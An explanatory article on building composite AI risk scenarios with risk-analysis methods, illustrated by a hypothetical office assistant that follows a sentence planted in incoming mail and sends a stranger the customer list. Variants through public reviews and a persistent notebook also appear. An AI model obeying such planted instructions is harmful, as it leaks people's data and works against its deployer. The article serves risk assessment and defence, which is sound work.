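# Composite AI Risk Scenarios: Combining Autonomous AI with Weapons, Malware and Online Platforms

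## What a composite AI risk scenario is

A composite AI risk scenario describes how two or more dangers or weaknesses, at least one of them involving an AI system, could together cause harm. People usually discuss malicious software, weapons, open online platforms and unsupervised AI separately. The writer of a composite scenario links two or more of them in one sequence of events. The technique comes from safety engineering, where analysts of nuclear plants and aircraft have long traced accidents step by step from the source of danger to the damage.

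In a hypothetical example, a company installs an AI office assistant that reads incoming mail, opens internal files and sends messages without anyone approving each one. The managers bought it after a few demonstrations in which it sorted invoices and answered polite customers. Some months later, a stranger sends a mostly ordinary message containing one sentence meant for any software that reads it, which requests a copy of the customer list. The assistant finds the list and sends it.

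The leak required three things at once: hostile mail, an assistant that sent replies unattended, and managers who did not know that it might follow instructions in the text it reads. Criminals had been sending hostile mail long before the company had an assistant, and a clerk would have deleted this message. The assistant had answered honest correspondents unattended for months without trouble. Even with the managers unaware of the risk, someone would have noticed the odd reply if the assistant had only drafted it.

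### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, and *harm* is the damage that results when a hazard reaches people, property or institutions. The hostile mail is a hazard as soon as it arrives, but it does no harm until strangers have the customers' details. It is also an *existing hazard* because it would exist without the AI system, though AI can make it worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) points out that language models can already help with phishing, in which an attacker poses as a legitimate sender to trick the reader.

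An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or machines, as the office assistant does. A chatbot that only writes answers for a person to read is not an agent. *Autonomy* is how much the system does without a person approving each step. An assistant that files mail on its own but needs a person's approval before sending any has less autonomy than the company's assistant. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts the system to use, in this case the company. The company did not build the underlying model and knows little about how its developer trained it.

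A *barrier* is anything that can stop the chain of events before harm, such as the click needed to send a message, a filter on incoming mail or an alarm when a large file leaves the network. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) used "safeguard" in much the same sense in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to everyone, but crossing it in a rowboat is much riskier than crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They expressed this symbolically as risk = hazard / safeguards, and concluded that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

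They counted awareness among the safeguards, since a driver who knows about the hole around the corner is in less danger than one who doesn't. They also recalled a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If anyone had asked the man whether reaching in was risky, he would have said of course not. The company is in the same position. Because of its *incomplete understanding*, which is the difference between what a deployer believes an AI system will do and what it does, the company lacks the awareness that would have prompted it to build other safeguards.

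### Risk as three answers

For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. A scenario is the answer to "what can happen?". Each scenario *s* then gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

One line on the company's list might read "the assistant sends the customer list to a stranger", with a probability for the coming year and a loss in euros.

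Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as "probability *and* consequence", and to keep the list, because they thought the common shorthand "probability times consequence" was misleading. Suppose a catastrophic leak would cost a company €5 million and happens once a century, while misaddressed mail costs it €50,000 every year. Both average €50,000 a year, but the misaddressed mail is a nuisance, while the leak could close the company.

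Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites this definition when setting out quantitative risk analysis. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply it to AI alongside a similar one from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards. ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include beneficial effects. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prioritize the Guide 51 definition for advanced AI because the aim there is to protect people from harm.

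Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an analysis of accidents at nuclear plants, objected that any list of scenarios is finite while the possibilities are infinite, and that the ones to worry about are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point about the formalism and added a line, N + 1, for every scenario not otherwise on the list. The analyst must assign that line a probability using whatever evidence there is. Composite scenarios tend to end up there, because someone who lists hazards one at a time will write down "hostile mail" and "assistant makes a mistake" but may never write down the two together. This is why analysts use systematic methods such as morphological analysis, which examines every combination of a problem's elements.

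### More than the sum

Not every pair of risks makes a composite scenario. The harm from A and B together has to exceed the sum of the harms that each would do separately:

H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

Bales applies a stronger version of this criterion to a "polycrisis", in which harms from AI such as disinformation, cyberattacks and wider access to weapons aggravate one another until they amount to a catastrophe. The joint harm must be *much* greater than the sum of the separate harms. Since nobody can observe the future, Bales compares expected harms. The same comparison works for one company. The figures here are invented.

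| Situation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Hostile mail, no assistant | €20,000 |
| Assistant, no hostile mail | €10,000 |
| Both, managers unaware of the weakness | €150,000 |
| Both, managers aware and a person approves outgoing files | €40,000 |

Separately, the two hazards cost a total of €30,000 a year, because staff sometimes fall for a hostile email and the assistant sometimes sends a message to the wrong customer. Together they cost €150,000, because three times a year the assistant obeys an email that staff would have deleted, at €40,000 each time. Neither hazard alone would cause that extra €120,000. The last row shows the cost of the managers not knowing about the weakness. Once they know, they have someone approve every outgoing file. That person stops eleven leaks in twelve, which reduces the extra cost to €10,000.

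The arithmetic follows from what a composite scenario is. If a path to harm needs both A and B, it does no damage when either is missing, so none of its damage appears in H(A) or H(B) and all of it counts as excess. (The total can still come out lower if the combination also saves money somewhere, say because the assistant filters out mail that used to fool the staff.)

Suppose the company also runs a chatbot on its website that occasionally quotes a wrong price, which costs €5,000 a year. The assistant's misaddressed messages cost €10,000, so the two together cost €15,000. Both are AI risks at the same firm in the same year, but neither affects the other. They would become a composite if the assistant began sending out contracts with prices copied from the chatbot.

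Bales warns against double counting, so an email that would have fooled a clerk anyway counts only toward the €20,000, even if the assistant answers it first. The division into hazards is also partly a matter of convenience. One could divide disinformation by day of the week, as Bales remarks, but the split would not be informative. Expected loss is the kind of single number that Kaplan and Garrick distrusted. It is good enough for detecting an interaction, but describing the company's risk still requires the full list.

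National security analysts often split risk differently, into threat (who acts, and why), vulnerability (where a system can fail) and consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers, applies this scheme to AI. In the office case, the threat is the criminals, and the vulnerability is an unattended assistant that its owners misunderstand. The briefing also predicts that most failures will come from how organisations build models into real systems, rather than from models in isolation. This is a judgement, since the briefing gives no incident counts to support it, but the leaked customer list is a failure of this type.

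### Forecasts, taxonomies and tests of ability

A scenario describes something that could plausibly happen, so someone who writes down the leak of the customer list is not predicting that it will happen this year. Bales compares this to NASA, whose engineers study how a mission could fail without arguing that it will. They look for failures plausible enough to deserve exploration or precaution, which is a much weaker standard than being likely.

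A composite scenario also differs from a taxonomy, which sorts risks into kinds. Bales borrows a taxonomy that divides harms from AI into misuse, accidents and systemic effects. The leak fits it badly because the criminal intended the leak and the company did not, so it is both misuse and an accident. A taxonomy can remind an analyst of hazards to consider, but it doesn't show the order of events, so it can't help the analyst decide where to put a barrier.

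Confusing a scenario with a test of a model's ability matters more in practice, because such tests supply most of the published numbers. Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, never its output. Suppose a laboratory finds that the assistant's model ignores 99 per cent of the instructions that testers plant in its mail. A firm that receives 300 hostile mails a year can then expect the assistant to obey three of them a year, while a firm that receives ten can expect it to obey one in a decade. The laboratory did not measure how much hostile mail a firm receives, nor which files the assistant can open and who checks its outgoing messages, which determine whether an obeyed instruction does any damage.

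Touzet and colleagues therefore define risk modelling as the combination of scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which attaches likelihood and severity to those steps. They argue that estimates alone cannot give a comprehensive picture of the risk, and that scenarios can be used to compare risks only when they include estimates.

### Who writes scenarios

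Governments write scenarios to compare dangers that have little in common. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues cite as an example, plots threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. Before setting a premium for the company with the assistant, an insurer would want to know what could go wrong, how often, and at what cost. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with reducing risks in finance and insurance, though they don't describe insurers modelling AI agents. Researchers write scenarios partly to fill gaps. The same paper finds that public examples for AI tend to stay within one domain, such as cyber or biological risk, and don't usually cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. If that is right, the published work is thinnest on combinations that cross domains.

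Developers of the most capable models also have a legal reason, because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk here means, roughly, large-scale harm that stems from the most advanced capabilities. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups for its safety and security chapter.

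A provider that signs this chapter must identify the systemic risks of its model. These always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each identified risk, the provider develops "appropriate" scenarios, whose number and level of detail must also be "appropriate". It then models the risk, which the Code defines as specifying the pathways through which the risk might materialise. The modelling must build on the scenarios and use methods that are at least state of the art. Finally, the provider estimates probability and severity, in words or in numbers. The scenarios, probability and severity correspond to Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. The provider reports the results to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, before the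 model reaches the market.

Other duties in the Code depend on the scenarios. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the malicious users relevant to the scenario. A provider can get lighter treatment for a new model on the ground that it is as safe as an older one only if the provider foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. The Code defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to such risk "alone or in combination with other factors". Its examples include autonomous operation, access to tools, weak human oversight and poor explainability, which could together form a composite scenario. However, the measure on scenarios does not tell providers to combine these factors.

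The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding. Signing and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*), and providers may show compliance by other means. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*, 2026). Fines run up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, but it did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

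The AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional ones for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler (2026), a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

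It is less clear how much the rules will reveal. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risk, which makes their results hard to compare. The Code's safety chapter also covers only the providers of models, not the businesses that use them. Providers should consider the software that others may foreseeably build their model into, but a leak of one firm's customer list is far too small to count as a systemic risk, so the Code doesn't require anyone to write the scenario for the office assistant.

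## Choosing the elements and generating combinations

An analyst who wants to find combinations such as the office leak first lists possible elements, then works through their combinations systematically.

### Where the elements come from

One place to start is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere compile from existing lists of AI risks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,725 entries from 74 such lists and classifies each entry by cause and by type of harm. Cause covers whether a person or an AI system brought about the harm, whether they did so on purpose, and whether it happened before or after the system went into use. The types of harm fall into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

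An analyst at the company with the office assistant would find useful material in at least three subdomains: security weaknesses in AI systems, overreliance by users, and leaks of sensitive information. The loss of the customer list involves all three. But the database lists each risk separately, and the leak fits the causal classification no better than the division into misuse and accidents. It would probably go under "other", the label for unclear causes. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which covers an earlier version with 1,612 entries, gave that label to 20 per cent of entries for who caused the harm and to 31 per cent for intent.

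They also found that the average source covered 8 of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covered 19, so an analyst who works from a single published list will probably start with gaps. The number of times a risk appears in the database is a poor guide to its importance, because it reflects what people write about. Only 5 per cent of the documents mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting. The subdomains are also coarse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database's website, puts cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm into one subdomain, so an analyst who wants to combine malware with a weapon in a scenario has to use the individual entries.

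Attack catalogues start from what attackers do. MITRE ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, divides attacks on computer systems into tactics (the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as getting in) and techniques (how the attacker achieves it, such as phishing). According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. It includes new techniques that involve AI, and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

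A sister catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about agents and language models, and a filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones. With this filter, an analyst can build one set of combinations from established attacks and keep the speculative ones separate. The project also wrote playbooks for rehearsing attacks, beginning with *prompt injection* against company chatbots. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read, which is how the stranger got the customer list. Because ATLAS catalogues attacks, it leaves out elements such as a manager's decision to buy an assistant after three good demonstrations.

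*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) begins with the AI system instead. Its framework, from researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, borrows from the methods engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. The top level of its taxonomy has four categories of "aspect", shown here with the office assistant as the example.

| Category | What it covers | Office assistant |
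|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Searching files, composing replies |
| Domain knowledge | What the system knows about | Invoices, customers, business correspondence |
| Affordances | The inputs, settings and surroundings through which it acts | The mailbox, the file server, no approval step |
| Impact domains | Where the harm lands | Customers' privacy, the company's finances |

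Each category is divided into groups of aspects, then single aspects, clusters of hazards and individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to be complete, but the individual hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add those that apply to their own system. Wisakanto and colleagues refer them to ATT&CK and the AI Risk Repository for ideas. For instance, an assessor who reads the ATT&CK entry on phishing might think of an AI system that writes a personal lure for each victim, and would file that hazard under knowledge of psychology. The categories overlap on purpose, because a strict division would hide the connections the assessor is looking for.

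### From single aspects to pairs

Wisakanto and colleagues offer three ways of searching the taxonomy. In *bottleneck analysis*, the assessor raises one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, holds the others fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. For an impact domain, the assessor asks how much damage the system could do if the people affected became much more vulnerable.

Bottleneck analysis changes one thing at a time, so it can miss risks that require two changes. Suppose the company had bought a more cautious assistant that can open files but needs a clerk's approval to send anything and has no access to the bank account. The assessor first gives it access to the account. A hostile email could now lead it to attempt a payment, but the clerk would refuse. The assessor then takes that access away and removes the clerk instead. The assistant could now leak files but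 not send money. The assessor never considers an assistant with account access and no clerk, which could pay a stranger.

*Competence-incompetence analysis* considers two kinds of hazard in the same system. A competence-based hazard arises when the system succeeds at something people don't want, and an incompetence-based hazard arises when it fails at something they do want. Sending an invoice to the wrong customer is purely incompetence. The leak involved both, because the assistant was skilled enough to find the right file among thousands but did not recognise that a stranger's sentence was not an order from the company. A less capable assistant would have failed to find the list, and the company would have been safer. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms, and point out that the usual measures of accuracy and robustness mostly detect incompetence-based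 ones. The larger harms are a forecast, but the measurement problem already applies to the company, whose demonstrations could only have revealed an assistant that sorted invoices badly.

The third search, *aspect interaction analysis*, deals directly with combinations. The assessor takes two aspects and asks three questions about them.

- **Does the pair enable a risk that neither aspect creates alone?** An assistant that obeys text in its mail can do little if it cannot send anything, and one that sends mail but ignores strangers' orders is safe from this attack. With both traits it can leak files.
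- **Does the pair amplify an existing risk?** Any assistant sometimes picks the wrong recipient. If it can attach the whole customer database, the same slip exposes thousands of people where it used to expose one.
- **Does the pair transform the risk into a different kind?** Give the assistant a permanent notebook in which it stores useful facts from its mail. A planted sentence can then affect it every morning, long after someone has deleted the message, and a single incident has become a standing weakness.

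But the office leak needed three conditions, and the managers' ignorance has no obvious place among the four categories. A search that stopped at pairs might have found only part of it. Checking every triple is hard work, because 30 aspects make 435 pairs but 4,060 triples. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system, which together allow sophisticated planning of attacks. They advise assessors to collect such dangerous triples from known and imagined threats without trying every one. This is a sensible way to save work, but it brings back some of the reliance on imagination that the taxonomy was supposed to reduce.

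### The case for keeping risks apart

The large AI developers mostly organise their work around a short list of separate dangers, which they set out in frontier AI frameworks, their company policies for extreme risks from the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains the reasoning. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

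The Frontier Model Forum says a risk suits this type of framework if it has four features. The model must add danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines provide. The harm must be severe and large, on the order of many casualties or tens of billions of dollars. A credible pathway to the harm must exist, even if it is unlikely. And the harm must be able to happen quickly or be hard to reverse, so that nobody can count on fixing it afterwards. The Forum reports a growing consensus that three domains qualify: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a system pursuing aims that conflict with its developers' intentions. Each member's framework covers at least two of them.

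A short list of domains is practical because halting a model's release is expensive, and a company that did so for every item on a list of 1,725 risks would never release anything. Each domain also has its own specialists, and developers can set a threshold for it, which is the level of ability at which they add safeguards or stop.

Wisakanto and colleagues object that these frameworks rely on narrow pictures of the threat and overlook interactions among a model's abilities and between different systems. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques from finance, aviation and other industries, Koessler and Schuett (2023) similarly warn that catastrophic risks may be intertwined with other risks, so assessing each in isolation may not give the full picture. For example, a model might fall slightly short of the thresholds for both cyberattacks and autonomy. If a different team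 tests each ability, both will report that the model passed, but neither will have tested what a moderately good hacker can do when it works for a week without supervision.

This gap arises when each domain has its own test and threshold, and no one is responsible for risks that span domains. The four features don't cause it, because they describe outcomes, and a composite scenario can also have a severe, credible and irreversible outcome. The Frontier Model Forum describes analysts who start from a catastrophe and work back to how AI might contribute, alongside the attacker's other tools. It also expects developers to revise the list as evidence accumulates. A developer could keep the three domains as a list of outcomes to prevent and still test combinations of abilities that lead to them.

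Covering more threats also usually means studying each in less depth. Wisakanto and colleagues admit this and choose coverage, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Where a single outcome is as bad as a biological attack, a mediocre answer may not be good enough, and a developer has reason to keep its specialists. The company with the office assistant has no such reason, because its likely losses fall outside all three domains. It would do better to spend its time on combinations.

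### Morphological analysis and the consistency check

Once the company has chosen its elements, it could study them one at a time, starting with autonomy and then access. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield that did this. They listed factors such as the speed of AI development and the number of competing developers, which gave 486 possible combinations, and then considered almost every factor separately. The drawback is that a preference about one factor can depend on another. Someone may prefer that advanced AI arrive in 20 years instead of five and that it be easy to make safe. But if it is easy to make safe, they might want it sooner.

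*Morphological analysis* considers the factors together. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky pioneered it, and *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) presents it as a way to investigate all the relationships in a problem that has many dimensions and is hard to measure. The analyst lists the dimensions, gives each a few possible values, and treats each combination of one value per dimension as a possible situation. The company's grid might look like this.

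| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Only drafts / acts with approval / acts unattended |
| Deployer's understanding | Tested with hostile input / saw demonstrations only / unaware that it is running |
| Existing hazard | Hostile mail / malicious software / open online platform |
| Access | No access beyond chat / mail and files / mail, files and payments |
| Time to detection | Minutes / weeks |

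The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of values:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162

Some of the 162 stories would make no sense. The *consistency check* removes these without anyone having to read the stories. For each pair of values from different dimensions, the analyst asks whether both can hold together. The four dimensions with three values each form six pairs of dimensions, and each of these has nine pairs of values, which makes 54. Time to detection has two values, so pairing it with each of the other four dimensions adds six pairs of values each time, or 24 in all. The analyst therefore has 78 questions to answer.

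Ruling out a pair of values removes every combination that contains it. Having no access beyond chat contradicts both "acts with approval" and "acts unattended", because the assistant has nothing to act on. The other three dimensions can take any value, so each contradiction removes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. That leaves 162 − 36 = 126 combinations.

Checking pairs of values saves more work as the grid grows. Ten dimensions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs to judge. Ritchey (2022) writes in *General Morphological Analysis* that the check can shrink a typical field by 90 or even 99 per cent. The office grid shrinks by only 22 per cent, as expected for a small grid whose values are mostly compatible.

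Ritchey gives three reasons for removing a pair. Some pairs are logical contradictions, such as chat-only access and unattended action. Others are too improbable in practice to keep. The analyst may also exclude a pair on normative grounds, because it ought not to happen, and Ritchey advises making these exclusions carefully and labeling them clearly.

In risk work, only logical exclusions are really safe. An analyst might think it absurd that managers would be unaware of an assistant with access to payments, and delete that pair, which removes another 18 combinations and leaves 108. The deleted combinations include the employee in accounts who connected a personal assistant to the bank to get home earlier, a case the company needed to know about. A normative exclusion can do even more damage. If the analyst removes unattended payments because company policy forbids them, the grid will omit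 the cases in which employees break that policy.

The leak is one of the 126 remaining combinations: unattended, demonstrations only, hostile mail, mail and files, and detection in weeks. Eight of the combinations that differ from it by a single value also remain, and the company can learn from some of them. If detection takes minutes, the leak still happens because one message is enough, so a faster alarm would help mainly against repeated leaks. If an open platform replaces hostile mail, the stranger posts the sentence in a public review that the assistant reads, and a mail filter is useless. If payments are added, the stranger can ask for money.

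Three values may be compatible in pairs but impossible together, so some analysts also check triples. A more serious limit is that the grid can only combine what the analyst put into it. The office grid has no dimension for who receives the alarm, so checking its combinations will not reveal a company where the alarm goes to someone who left last year. The grid reduces the number of scenarios covered by Kaplan and Garrick's extra line for unlisted scenarios, but that line is still needed. A combination also does not specify the order of events, which the analyst needs in order to turn it into a chain of events.

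### Fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied morphological analysis to the future of advanced AI early on. Kilian and Ventura were at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, as was Bailey. They chose 14 dimensions, among them how quickly AI systems gain ability, how widely they spread, how countries compete over them and how strong international governance is. Each dimension had three or four possible "conditions". Ten dimensions with three conditions and four with four give

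3¹⁰ × 4⁴ = 15,116,544

combinations. The paper's text speaks of 47 conditions, but its own multiplication and its table of results both contain 46. The slip does not affect the product.

Kilian and colleagues then sent questionnaires to researchers, companies and online forums concerned with AI risk, and received 42 responses on impact and 79 on likelihood. Respondents rated each condition on its own. A very rapid jump in AI abilities had the highest average impact, 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by an international arms race at 0.86. Each pair of conditions then got the average of its two impact scores and the average of its two likelihood scores. For example, human-level general AI had an impact of 0.74 and a competitive transition to advanced AI had 0.5, so the pair got 0.62, which the paper rounds to 0.6.

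Averaging separate ratings cannot show how two conditions act together. The average always lies between the two scores, so a pair can never score worse than its worse member, but a composite scenario is by definition worse than either of its parts. In the office example, averaging the separate losses from hostile mail and the assistant would give €15,000 a year, a tenth of the loss when both are present.

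Averaging also fails for likelihood. The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of the less likely one, but the rapid jump scored 0.45 for likelihood and the arms race 0.67, which average to 0.56. The scores are better read as ratings than as probabilities, because the three for when advanced AI will arrive (in under 20 years, in 20 to 40, in over 40) add up to 1.51. In that case, the pair scores don't measure the likelihood of a combination.

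The consistency check seems to have excluded few pairs. The paper's example of an inconsistent pair is a condition matched with itself. Kilian and colleagues ended up with 1,120 pairs. However, 46 conditions in 14 dimensions allow only 981 pairs across dimensions, or 1,035 if pairs within a dimension are included, so some pairs must appear more than once.

An algorithm then grouped pairs with similar scores into four clusters. The researchers set the number of clusters, as this method requires, and wrote a scenario for each one. "Balancing Act" has slow progress and inward-looking countries, while "Emergence" has an arms race and a sudden leap in ability outside the West. The scenarios are readable and usefully different. But conditions with similar scores need not occur together, so the clustering gives little reason to think that an arms race would come with a sudden leap. The paper's correlations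 don't establish that link either, because they describe how the ratings moved together, and people can rate two things alike without believing that one leads to the other.

Convergence Analysis credits the study with reducing millions of combinations to a manageable number, and adds that the four scenarios are only as predictive as the expert forecasts behind them. That is fair, but more accurate forecasts would not fix the averages. Fixing those would have required respondents to judge the pairs. The paper is most useful as an inventory of dimensions and as a demonstration of how quickly combinations can become too numerous for people to judge.

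In a more recent project, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team cut 25 factors to nine by dropping those that were mainly causes or effects of the others. Each remaining factor could be yes or no, giving 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team then looked for pairs and triples to exclude.

One of the triples the team excluded combined a clear front-runner in AI, a narrow American lead over China, and no international agreement. The team thought any two of these were possible together, but not all three. It also judged that the United States and China would not enter an arms race unless AI had begun to automate AI research, so it excluded an arms race without such automation as unrealistic. It left out a third combination, powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) without large-scale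 misuse, for a reason unrelated to plausibility. It stated openly that it thought scenarios with misuse mattered more for policy.

The grid has 512 combinations of yes-or-no values, and excluding one pair of values removes a quarter of them, or 128. The four exclusions that CFG describes would together leave 210. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, revised them with outside experts and assigned no likelihoods.

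The exclusion for relevance is reasonable in a document for policymakers, but later readers who count the scenarios and see that open-weight models always lead to misuse might mistake this for a finding. An analyst can prevent this by keeping a list of deleted pairs with the reason for each. The list is also the first thing to review when the world changes, because pairs deleted as unrealistic can become realistic, unlike those deleted as contradictory.

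### Asking how one element changes another

The consistency check gives a yes or no for each pair. In *cross-impact analysis*, experts estimate how likely each event is, and then how much the occurrence of one would raise or lower the likelihood of another. In the office grid, for example, a leak is probably a good deal more likely to go unnoticed for weeks if the assistant acts unattended. The reverse question, whether slow detection makes the company more likely to leave the assistant unattended, has a different answer, so the 78 pairs can require up to 156 estimates.

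Koessler and Schuett list cross-impact analysis among the techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries. They like that it accounts for interactions, can produce numbers, and lets experts contribute remotely and anonymously. However, they only "encourage" its use, while they "strongly recommend" risk taxonomies and the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements.

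They also cite the study by Kilian and colleagues as an example of cross-impact analysis, but it fits that description only loosely. The researchers looked for relationships between conditions, but they told respondents to rate each condition independently, so no one was asked how one condition would affect another. This is understandable, because with 46 conditions, asking about all 981 pairs in both directions would have required 1,962 questions per person. Using a smaller grid or dividing the pairs among several groups of experts would have made it feasible.

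The technique is incomplete for composite scenarios because it considers the likelihood of harm but not its severity. Access to the whole customer database, for example, does not make misaddressed messages more frequent, but it makes them much worse. To catch this, an analyst also has to use the amplification question from Wisakanto and colleagues and ask, for each pair, how much the first element would increase the harm from the second.

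### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can do part of the writing. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using language models to suggest new hazards, alongside assessors, subject experts and other stakeholders, provided a person curates the results. They relate this to "scenario discovery", a family of foresight techniques for exploring possible futures. MITRE is moving in a similar direction with ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project has turned ATLAS into a knowledge graph, a network of linked entries that users can query, and plans to build an AI agent on top of it.

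Writing a paragraph about each of the 126 combinations in the office grid would take an analyst days, but a model could draft them all in minutes. It could also give a first answer to each of the 78 consistency questions, with a reason, so that the analyst could concentrate on the doubtful ones.

How the analyst prompts the model probably matters a good deal. If asked only for risks from office assistants, a model that learned from published text will tend to list the risks people already write about, and the uneven coverage in the AI Risk Repository suggests how lopsided that list would be. A grid counteracts this tendency by making the model write about combinations that nobody has discussed. However, a model will produce a fluent story for almost any combination, including an impossible one, and fluency makes a story easy to believe. The analyst should therefore rule out logically contradictory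 combinations before anyone reads the drafts.

When a model can draft scenarios quickly, the work shifts from writing them to reading them. If it produces 10,000 scenarios and 12 of them are new and serious, the company benefits only if someone finds those 12. One way to measure the benefit would be to take a real incident and give a model only the elements that people knew about beforehand. The test would measure whether the right combination appears in the model's drafts and how many useless ones a reader has to get through first.

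## Turning a combination into a chain of events

In the company's grid, the office leak is one combination of five values. The combination doesn't show what happened first, what made the next step possible, or where someone could have stopped the leak. An analyst has to work that out by examining how each element acts on the others.

### How one element acts on another

Natural disaster researchers have dealt with this problem for longer than AI researchers. In *Hazard interactions and interaction networks (cascades) within multi-hazard methodologies*, Gill and Malamud (2016) object to mapping floods, landslides and earthquakes separately and then overlaying the maps. The combined maps show which hazards threaten a town, but not that one hazard can cause another. In earlier work, they checked all 441 pairings of 21 natural hazards and found a possible interaction in 90 of them.

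Gill and Malamud distinguish three relationships. One hazard can *trigger* another, as when a tropical storm sets off landslides. It can also make another hazard more probable without setting it off, as when a wildfire strips the vegetation that held a slope together. In *catalysis*, a third factor strengthens the link between two hazards, while the opposite effect, *impedance*, weakens it. Road building seems to have made the 2005 Kashmir earthquake more likely to set off landslides, which is an example of catalysis. They also consider hazards that coincide, such as a storm that arrives after volcanic ash has blocked the drains, and disasters that leave a community less able to cope with the next one.

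A writer of AI scenarios can sort all this into five effects.

| Effect | Natural disaster | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers another element | A storm sets off a landslide | A planted sentence starts a search for the customer list |
| Makes it likelier | A wildfire strips a slope that later slides | The company advertises the assistant's address, and more hostile mail arrives |
| Removes a barrier | Ash blocks the drains before a storm | The assistant replaces the clerk who used to delete such mail |
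| Enlarges the damage | Rain and a high tide flood the same street | The assistant can open the whole customer database |
| Weakens the response | An earthquake wrecks the hospital that flood victims will need | False alarms have taught staff to ignore real ones |

The effects need different barriers. A filter can stop a trigger, but it won't replace the missing clerk or make staff respond to an alarm they have learned to ignore.

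Links can also form a loop. A storm can cause landslides that dam a river, the flooding can erode the slopes, and the slopes can slide again. A grid of pairs contains every link in that loop, but readers can see the loop only when the links are in order.

Disaster researchers can sometimes measure an interaction by simulation. *AutoCF* (2026) models flooding from the sea, rain and rivers, both separately and together. Across about 2,400 square kilometres, the combined flood was more than 10 centimetres deeper than the worst of the three alone. The extra depth there averaged 23.5 centimetres and reached almost two metres at one point. Exceeding the worst single flood is an easier test than the one for a composite scenario, because a combined flood can do that and still be shallower than all three added together. AI analysts have no equivalent physical model for the effects of a leaked customer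 list, so they have to defend each link with incidents, experiments or argument.

### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

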